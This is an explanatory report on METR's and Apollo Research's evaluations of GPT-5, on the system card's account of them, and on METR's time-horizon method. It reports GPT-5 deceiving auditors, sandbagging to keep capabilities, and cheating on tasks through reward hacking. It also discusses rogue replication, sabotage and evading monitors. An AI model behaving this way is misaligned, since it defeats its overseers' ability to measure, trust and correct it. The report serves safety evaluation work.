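# METR's and Apollo Research's evaluations of GPT-5 and how OpenAI's system card reported them

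## GPT-5, its system card and the two outside evaluators

GPT-5 is an AI system that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, both in ChatGPT and to software developers. OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) with it. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a new model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI ran most of the tests in the card, and outside groups ran the rest, including METR and Apollo Research. METR tested whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, and Apollo tested whether it would deceive the people it worked for. OpenAI summarised both evaluations in the card, and METR and Apollo also published their own longer accounts.

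### The models behind the name

GPT-5 consisted of several models and a router, software that chose which model should answer. Most questions went to gpt-5-main, a fast model, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before replying. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request, so typing "think hard about this" could send a question to the slower model. After a user reached a usage limit, "mini" versions of both models took over. Developers could skip the router and call gpt-5-thinking directly. ChatGPT also offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, the same model with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI mostly did not test that setting separately because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results a strong proxy.

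METR and Apollo both tested gpt-5-thinking. Their findings do not necessarily apply to gpt-5-main, the model that answered easy questions in ChatGPT. Apollo refers to gpt-5-thinking as "GPT-5", and this report does the same. GPT-5 is usually compared with its predecessor, o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

The long system card covers factual errors, flattery, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) and much else before it turns to capabilities that could do severe harm. OpenAI publishes all this partly because its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), commits it to publishing the scope of its testing for major releases, the results for each category of capability it tracks and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise. OpenAI also says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)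 that putting summaries of outside evaluations into system cards builds trust, because the public can see how external input shapes the company's own assessments. Many readers will therefore first see METR's and Apollo's findings in OpenAI's wording, in the same document where OpenAI explains why it thought a release acceptable.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It was formerly called ARC Evals, according to an EA Forum entry. METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. According to its own list of evaluations, METR had been testing OpenAI's models since GPT-4 in March 2023, and it evaluated GPT-5 in partnership with the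 company.

For GPT-5, METR worked from threat models. A threat model is a specified way in which a model could come to cause severe harm, and METR considered these:

- GPT-5 speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold.
- GPT-5 strategically misleads researchers about what it can do, or sabotages further AI development.
- GPT-5 achieves rogue replication, meaning that it acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of humans while evading shutdown.

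METR tentatively judged all of them unlikely, partly on the strength of background information that OpenAI supplied.

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, specializes in studying scheming, which *About Apollo* defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's system cards had included Apollo's results since GPT-4o's in August 2024, according to the list in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*. Apollo was still a nonprofit when it tested GPT-5. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that it would build products for monitoring AI agents alongside its research (Apollo Research, 2026).

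Apollo Research tested GPT-5's ability and inclination to act covertly or deceptively. OpenAI and Apollo define a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. For example, a model acts covertly if it deliberately reports a false sensor reading to an auditor. Apollo's 26 evaluations included more than 4,600 runs across more than 180 environments (simulated situations with a task and some tools). Apollo found that GPT-5 acted deceptively less often than o3 but still did so in some scenarios.

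METR mostly tested GPT-5's capabilities, while Apollo focused more on how it would behave. METR's fairly reassuring findings are compatible with Apollo's less reassuring ones, because a model can be far too weak to cause a catastrophe and still lie about a task it failed.

The two groups also differ on compensation. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, while Apollo argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay.

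The card lists other outside testers. SecureBio covered biology, Pattern Labs covered hacking, and Microsoft's AI Red Team covered a wide range of harms. Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also did testing.

### Reasoning traces, helpful-only models and sandbagging

gpt-5-thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI keeps most of this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, from the public. METR could read the traces in some of its assessments, and Apollo could read them at a limited rate. In one of METR's tests, the model correctly identified the task in its trace as METR's well-known "Fix Embedding" challenge. The answer alone might not have shown that the model had recognised the test.

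A helpful-only model is one the developer has trained to comply with any request, including harmful ones. Testers want one because they learn very little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the task. In SecureBio's agent and long-form biology tests, for example, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version attempted the tasks. On a long task in designing plasmids (small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes), the helpful-only version scored 0.825, almost the same as the helpful-only version of o3 at 0.830. Apollo also ran a helpful-only GPT-5, which gives some idea of how the model behaves without its safety training.

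Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a case of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a longer-term goal. If a model sandbags well enough, a low score is no longer evidence of low ability, which undermines any argument that the model is safe because it is weak.

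OpenAI has also described sandbagging as intentionally underperforming. The formal definition in its Preparedness Framework is wider and covers any response to a safety or capability test that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". A model that behaves honestly in tests but dishonestly elsewhere would meet this definition, even if it never got a question wrong on purpose.

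### Tracked and Research Categories

The Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sorts these capabilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has thresholds that oblige OpenAI to put safeguards in place when a model crosses them. At the High threshold, the safeguards must be ready before release, and at the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs them even during development. For AI self-improvement, High means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it triggers stronger security controls. Critical means, roughly, that AI research has become fully automated.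 The Research Categories, which have no such thresholds, are sandbagging, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI commits to studying these and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible, and it lists only "potential" responses to them.

OpenAI still uses the thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

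OpenAI put METR's findings under AI Self-Improvement, a Tracked Category, and Apollo's under Sandbagging, a Research Category. Reaching the High threshold in AI Self-Improvement has consequences, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-5-thinking had improved modestly but had not reached it. Sandbagging has no such threshold, so no particular rate of covert action would by itself have obliged OpenAI to hold GPT-5 back.

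Neither heading fits very closely. Only one of METR's threat models, the speed-up of AI research, is directly about self-improvement, and METR's tenfold figure is a different test from OpenAI's High threshold. Rogue replication is closer to autonomous replication and adaptation, one of OpenAI's Research Categories. Apollo's results on evaluation awareness fit the wide definition of sandbagging because they bear on whether GPT-5 acts differently when it notices a test. But a false report to an auditor looks more like undermining safeguards, since OpenAI's definition of that category explicitly mentions deception.

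The choice of heading could matter a little because the two headings call for different responses. For sandbagging, the potential response OpenAI lists is to find a better way to measure the model's real ability or to assume a conservative upper bound. The heading for undermining safeguards applies to any model with High capability in a Tracked Category, and the response is to require that the case for the safeguards hold up against whatever tendency the testers found. OpenAI was already treating gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Arguably, then, OpenAI should have considered Apollo's findings on deception in the case for the biological safeguards. OpenAI does not explain in the card why it chose one heading over the other.

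### Dates and versions

- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issues the version of the Preparedness Framework that applied to GPT-5.
- Before the release: METR evaluates gpt-5-thinking over three weeks. Apollo runs its tests before the release as well.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and publishes the system card. METR's own report has the same date.
- After the card, in an undated post: Apollo publishes its own account, with stricter measurements and a changed view of one result.
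- 19 November 2025: OpenAI describes how it works with outside testers, including its practice of reviewing what they publish. On the same day METR restates its GPT-5 conclusion in a report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- 24 April 2026: OpenAI adds a section to the GPT-5 card.

In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the system card on how well a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's reasoning trace (chain-of-thought monitoring). It became section 5, so the numbers of all later sections rose by one. METR's part moved from 5.1.3.7 to 6.1.3.7, and Apollo Research's from 5.2.1 to 6.2.1. Citations from 2025 use the old numbers. The card still gives the deception rates Apollo originally reported, which Apollo has since revised slightly downward.

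This section uses three terms for how OpenAI handled the evaluators' findings. OpenAI *adopted* a finding if it repeated the finding along with the evaluator's reasons. It *condensed* a finding if it gave the result but left out reasons or detail. For example, the system card mentions that METR's full report includes cases of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task) but describes none of them. OpenAI *qualified* a finding if it added a limit or context of its own. For example, after giving Apollo's rates, it noted that the tests are designed to provoke deception and that nobody should expect the same rates in normal use. A finding can be both condensed and qualified.

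## METR's argument that GPT-5 posed little catastrophic risk

METR argued that GPT-5 was too weak to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, whatever its inclinations. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model needs certain capabilities to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to achieve rogue replication, or to sabotage AI development and mislead researchers.
2. GPT-5's measured capabilities fall far short of those.
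3. The measurements are not misleading. In particular, GPT-5 was not hiding what it could do.
4. So the risk of a catastrophe by any of these routes is low.

METR supported the third step by checking GPT-5's reasoning traces and questioning OpenAI about the model's training. The argument is slightly circular here, because METR also wanted to show that GPT-5 could not mislead researchers about its capabilities.

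The first step is the hardest to check because nobody can run a realistic trial of rogue replication against real police and banks. METR instead has to infer whether a model could do it from the model's scores on software tasks.

### What each threat would take

METR's main measure was the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled human. A short horizon is reassuring only if dangerous projects are long and leave little room for error. METR explained why it thinks they are and do in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

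METR defines the tenfold speed-up relative to researchers who have no AI assistance. If a model instantly writes code that would take a researcher an hour, the researcher still has to review, correct and understand it. If that takes a fraction *r* of an hour, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*r*. METR thinks *r* is probably above 10% in at least some areas, so the speed-up there would stay below ten however fast the model writes. Tasks the model cannot help with also limit the speed-up. If they take up a tenth of a researcher's time, the overall speed-up cannot exceed ten. METR concluded that a tenfold speed-up would probably require close to full automation of engineering, with very little human oversight. Researchers could work that way only if the model rarely made mistakes.

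Rogue replication also requires reliability, in this case because the model would have to acquire money or computers and keep them while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams tried to find and stop it. METR expects that the model would need to carry out much more complex operations than its test tasks, and do so much more robustly. As a simplified illustration, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete ten steps only about 11% of the time.

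METR's argument about sabotage and deception also relies on the models being unreliable. In November it thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to complete tasks of more than two hours with 80% reliability, and it cited general evidence that current agents are bad at hiding sophisticated reasoning from monitors. Both points are stronger evidence against elaborate, sustained deception than against a small act of sabotage that takes ten minutes.

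### The levels at which METR would have become concerned

GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, and its 80% time horizon was about 26 minutes. According to a commentary that summarised METR's report soon after the release, dangerous projects often involve weeks of work, and METR would start to worry at a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability or 8 hours at 80%. Each level is about 18 times GPT-5's result. The top of METR's confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon, four and a half hours, is about a ninth of the 40-hour level.

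A short time horizon was not enough by itself for METR to conclude that GPT-5 posed little catastrophic risk. METR would also have worried if GPT-5 had shown a large new capability or signs of disguising its reasoning.

Forty hours is probably best read as the time horizon at which METR would stop being reassured, not necessarily the one at which a model becomes dangerous. This reading fits METR's statements in November 2025, when it projected that OpenAI's models would stay under 20 hours for the next six months and considered even 20 hours too low for a catastrophe through rogue replication or accelerated research.

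The 40-hour level gave a clear answer for GPT-5, but it was much harder to apply within a year. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship, and found that the model cheated on the test tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. The horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
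|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Sol's time horizon was therefore either well below or well above 40 hours, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

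### How OpenAI worded the conclusions

In the system card, OpenAI reports that METR "tentatively" concluded that each of the three threats was "unlikely". It also reports METR's fourth conclusion, that the first three hold "with some margin" and would probably still hold after some further development.

METR sounds more confident in its own words. The same commentary quotes METR as saying its argument rests on the assessment that GPT-5 lacks the prerequisite capabilities "by a large margin".

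The two margins measure slightly different things. The card's margin is how much better a model could get before the conclusions stopped holding, and OpenAI gives the example of an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR's "large margin" is the distance between GPT-5 and a dangerous model. A few lines further down, OpenAI also keeps the stronger claim that GPT-5's capabilities "seem far from sufficient" for these risks. The whole passage therefore gives roughly METR's view, but someone who reads only the numbered conclusions will think METR was less sure than it was, an error that does not favor OpenAI.

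OpenAI's system card includes METR's conclusions and its main reasons for them. METR reasoned that GPT-5's capabilities were on trend and far from sufficient to pose catastrophic risk, that there was limited evidence of sandbagging or disguised reasoning, and that the background information OpenAI provided raised no new concerns. The system card refers readers to METR's full report for the rest of the reasoning.

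OpenAI's system card does not explain why a tenfold speed-up or rogue replication would take long, reliable work, and it leaves out the levels of concern. Readers learn that GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes is far from enough, but not how long would be enough. This omission hardly matters for GPT-5, which falls well short either way, but it matters more for later models. Someone who had read only the GPT-5 card could not tell that GPT-5.6 Sol might have reached the 40-hour level of concern.

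### The tenfold test and OpenAI's own thresholds

Because OpenAI put METR's findings next to its own finding that GPT-5 fell short of High, it would be easy to take one as support for the other. The exact definitions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework show how far METR's test is from OpenAI's thresholds:

| | METR's tenfold test | OpenAI's High threshold | OpenAI's Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
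| What would meet it | AI researchers work more than ten times as fast | The effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months |
| Baseline | Researchers with no AI assistance | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | The pace of progress in 2024 |
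| Consequence | None set in advance | Stronger security controls | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

High is a much lower bar than a tenfold speed-up. It is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a good assistant, which would help them a lot but would not make them ten times as fast. A model could therefore be well past High and METR's first conclusion would still be true of it. But if GPT-5 was below High, it was not speeding anyone up tenfold.

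So OpenAI ran its own tests for the High threshold. One test gave models 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model tested. It also did best at reproducing code changes that OpenAI's staff had made. ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, scored higher than GPT-5 on machine-learning competitions and on a set of paid software jobs.

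OpenAI's Critical threshold is closer to METR's test, but METR measures how much faster researchers work, while one of OpenAI's two indicators for Critical is how much faster new models arrive. Researchers who work ten times as fast will not necessarily produce models ten times as fast, because experiments and training runs still take computing time. A tenfold speed-up for researchers could plausibly correspond to something like the fivefold speed-up in progress that OpenAI uses, but nobody knows the conversion. By June 2026 METR was using OpenAI's terms directly, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the following month, put the whole GPT-5.6 family below High.

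Outside critics disagree with parts of this scheme. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an online post, argues that Critical comes too late, since its first indicator is met only when a model already does AI research better than the best humans. The post proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, which is roughly 330 working hours, or about eight times METR's 40-hour level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also an online post, is less critical of the High threshold and treats models below it as not scary in this category. If that is right, OpenAI's finding about High was more reassuring than METR's finding about a tenfold speed-up.

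METR later made a criticism of Anthropic that also applies to METR's own tenfold test. Anthropic had argued that its Claude models posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before research was fully automated. A model that tripled the pace of AI research would pass the tenfold test but still leave much less time to deal with whatever came next. This only slightly weakens METR's argument about GPT-5, provided OpenAI was right that the model had not reached High.

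### From software tasks to real-world danger

The weakest premise in METR's argument is that a model that performs poorly on long software tasks could not do much harm in the world. This premise could be wrong if benchmark results understate what a model can do outside the test. If they overstate it, METR's argument is only safer.

METR argues that its benchmarks usually overstate what AI agents can do in messier settings, so they are more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. It found that agents could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. METR therefore treats its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what agents can do in such settings.

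METR also had experimental evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the developers believed AI was making them faster. METR then ran an AI agent on a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

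These results show that a model can score well on benchmarks and still be of little practical benefit, but they are weaker evidence about danger. The trial used tools from early 2025, before GPT-5, and it measured people working with AI on projects they already knew very well, which is probably where an assistant helps least. Harmful work also may not have to meet the standards of a careful software project, so code that a reviewer would reject might still be good enough for a thief.

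Another objection is that an agent could be bad with vending machines and still be good at hacking, which is close to the software tasks models do best and would be an obvious way to steal computing power. The system card has evidence on hacking that does not depend on time horizons. In tests by the security company Pattern Labs, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 five attack scenarios on simulated networks, and it completed none of them without hints. OpenAI warns that all such results are lower bounds, since better tools or prompts might get more out of a model. Still, they are consistent with METR's results, and they make rogue replication by hacking look unlikely for GPT-5.

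Another problem is that a model may be able to try more than once. A model that succeeds half the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. Repeated attempts don't help much with rogue replication, since a failed attempt may alert the people who can shut the model down, but they could help with sabotage, where a failed attempt to corrupt a dataset may look like an ordinary bug.

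### Why METR later narrowed the sabotage question

A few months after GPT-5's release, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage. Anthropic had considered nine routes, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and running unauthorised copies inside the company. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It thought that even a model that could reliably do hour-long software tasks would probably be far below the level needed for sabotage.

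But METR also called it a significant issue that Anthropic had not explained how it determined the complexity of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR wrote that sabotage "could conceivably be within reach of current systems" if a developer took no precautions at all. It added that a model could slow down safety work by steering a team in the wrong direction, which depends more on influence than on completing long, difficult tasks. On this view, the risk of sabotage depends partly on the developer's precautions, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

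Three weeks later, METR left general "lab sabotage" out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, noting that it had covered the subject for GPT-5. METR explained that it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and that a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the developer. It still assessed the narrower question of whether the model could tamper with the evidence about itself. It also obtained assurances, which it did not verify, that OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

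When METR restated its GPT-5 findings in that report's summary, it mentioned only automated research and rogue replication. It also acknowledged that undetected sabotage could make a later AI takeover harder to prevent, even if models had neither of those capabilities. Of METR's first three conclusions about GPT-5, the one about sabotage therefore has the least support from its later work, though METR did not say that it had been wrong about the model.

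In early 2026, METR got some of the deeper access it wanted when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. These models were newer than GPT-5, so the finding does not contradict what METR said about GPT-5. Robustness was the main remaining obstacle, and METR expected it to increase substantially within months. METR had also said in November that rogue replication would need robustness.

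## The measurement of GPT-5's time horizon

METR's case that GPT-5 was safe enough depends heavily on the model's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage by how long they take people. It does not mean that GPT-5 worked alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

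### From timed tasks to a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method METR used. They began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six of these, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Most of the others come from a collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Seven more are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each of which METR rates at eight hours.

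METR then hired professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR had no usable timing for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

These people were new to each task. When METR gave a few real problems from its own codebase to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that rate, a two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone who already knew the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

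Next, the AI model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run code and edit files. METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Tasks that closely resemble many others count for less in the fit. The curve for a given model is:

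```
log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

or equivalently

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

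### GPT-5's curve

In its November 2025 report, METR gave GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%. Those two figures fix the whole curve. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (137/26)^*β* must equal 4, which makes *β* about 0.83. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by about 44%. The curve predicts:

| Length of task for a human | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
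|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 8% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model with a short horizon can still complete some long tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon, for example, should complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

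The 50% success rate for two-hour tasks is also an average, and GPT-5's success rate varies widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates with new results, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if each had an independent 50% chance of success. Assuming even odds on the mixed third, the chance of at least one success in three tries is about 63%, compared with 88% if the attempts were independent.

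Other AI systems show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 26 systems. They found that a system's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and METR's type of curve were correct.

### What OpenAI reported

In the system card, OpenAI reported a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes) and 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. It described GPT-5's result as consistent with the long-term trend. It warned that GPT-5 might be close to saturating the test, which would leave too few unsolved tasks to measure a better model. But METR had found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved, and was confident that the model lacked the ability to solve them.

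Those seven tasks matter because benchmarks tend to contain some broken tasks that no model can pass. If GPT-5 had failed only broken tasks, its true horizon could have been far higher than the measured one. Seven genuine failures are not many, but they are enough to show that the benchmark still included fair tasks that GPT-5 failed.

The card's text doesn't explain how METR calculates a time horizon, but refers readers to METR's paper. It also omits the 80% horizon. It mentions that METR's full report contains robustness checks on the estimate and examples of reward hacking, but doesn't say how much any of these checks would change the estimate.

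The comparison with o3 supports the claim about the trend. The time horizon rose from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5 in just under four months, which corresponds to one doubling every six or seven months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR was less sure that this trend still held than the card suggests. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) noted that recent data suggested progress might have become faster.

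### How precise the figure is

METR calculates its confidence interval by bootstrapping: it draws thousands of random samples from its own data and refits the curve to each. It resamples groups of similar tasks, then individual tasks, then attempts. The interval for GPT-5 is wide, roughly a factor of two in each direction, mostly because a different choice of tasks could have changed the result considerably. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks in METR's original data between one and four hours long, the range that contains GPT-5's horizon.

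Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. If METR happened to choose unusually easy tasks, it would overestimate the time horizons of both o3 and GPT-5, so the ratio between them would change less than either horizon. This is why Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. But METR's argument about GPT-5 also relies on the absolute length of its horizon, because METR compares it with a fixed threshold for concern.

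The 80% horizon is less reliable. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warned that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. According to a reply on a forum page by tdko, the 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for AI systems, tasks that take a human 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take 30 minutes. If difficulty barely changes over that range, small changes in the data could greatly shift the point where a curve crosses 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon is probably less affected because it lies above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more steadily with task length.

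The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR tried about a dozen alternatives and found that reasonable ones could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. Oddly, when METR changed all the failures of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the curve shallower, which raised its predictions for long tasks. METR found no comparably large effect for other models.

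METR also examined errors in its measurements of task length, and estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Such errors tend to inflate the 50% horizons of models near the limit of the test, but METR found little effect on models released before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after GPT-5. None of this seems likely to have hidden a GPT-5 horizon of 40 hours, the level at which METR would have started to worry.

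### Token budgets, broken tasks and cheating

A model can score too low because it ran out of computation or because some tasks were impossible, and too high if it cheats and METR doesn't notice.

METR limits each attempt to a budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. To check whether the budget is too small, it recalculates the horizon at increasing levels of token use, counting attempts unfinished at each level as failures. If the horizon levels off before the budget runs out, more tokens probably would not help much. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model it tested in November 2025, 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It was less certain that GPT-5's budget was large enough. According to a forum comment from the time that quotes METR's report on GPT-5, the model could have benefited from a larger budget.

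METR's staff read through failed attempts to find broken tasks. Some tasks were ambiguous or required tools that the model did not have. In November METR removed seven problematic tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, from 137 minutes to roughly 175. Codex-Max's horizon rose by the same proportion, from 162 minutes to 208. (OpenAI's card also mentions seven tasks, but METR judged the failures on those to be genuine.) METR called the procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed attempts, where removing a task can only help the model.

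METR looks for reward hacking with AI monitors, keyword searches and human reviewers. When it finds a clear case of cheating that made an attempt look successful, it rescores the attempt as a failure. METR's progress report says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had "detected many cases of the model cheating", but gives no number.

An AI monitor checked 385 Codex-Max attempts and flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of these as cheating. Rescoring those 14 attempts, about 4% of the total, lowered the 50% horizon by roughly an hour, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. When METR instead counted the cheating as success and also removed the seven faulty tasks, it got a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours.

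Codex-Max was slightly more capable than GPT-5, so these figures give some idea of how far similar corrections might have moved GPT-5's result. Even the 17.4-hour limit is less than half of the 40-hour level.

GPT-5 might also have seen some tasks in training. About 15% of METR's later task suite is public, including the "Fix Embedding" task that GPT-5 recognised by name. METR found that most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10% when it used private tasks alone.

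### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026 METR introduced a larger task suite and used it to re-estimate GPT-5's horizon. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, so the lengths of most of them are estimates.

GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes (interval 68 to 281) to 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480). The 55% increase was the largest in METR's table of changes, though the new figure was still within the old interval. o3's horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121. METR had also moved to a different software platform for running its tests, but it attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

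Would METR have reached a different conclusion if it had had these numbers in August 2025? One way to tell is to count how many times the horizon would have to double to reach 40 hours:

| Estimate for GPT-5 | 50% time horizon | Doublings needed to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 138 minutes | 4.1 |
| Top of the original interval | 281 minutes | 3.1 |
| Revised | 214 minutes | 3.5 |
| Top of the revised interval | 480 minutes | 2.3 |

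The revision narrowed the gap between GPT-5's estimated horizon and 40 hours by a little over half a doubling. Even the top of the new interval is well short of 40 hours, so METR would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion about the model itself. METR's fourth conclusion, that there was room for another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5, also still holds. On the revised figures, GPT-5's horizon is about 1.8 times o3's, and another improvement of that size would give a horizon of a little over six hours.

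The revised figures suggest that the margin would not last as long. They imply that the time horizon doubled every four and a half months between o3 and GPT-5, compared with every six or seven months on the card's figures. Across all the models since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. At those rates, the projected time from GPT-5 to a 40-hour horizon falls from about 22 months to about 15.

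In March 2026 METR found that it had been applying regularization, a penalty on steep slopes, too strongly. This had made every model's curve slightly too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Fixing the mistake, unlike the earlier change, lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 20%. Even a 20% reduction would leave GPT-5 at about 171 minutes, still above the original estimate.

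### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the test

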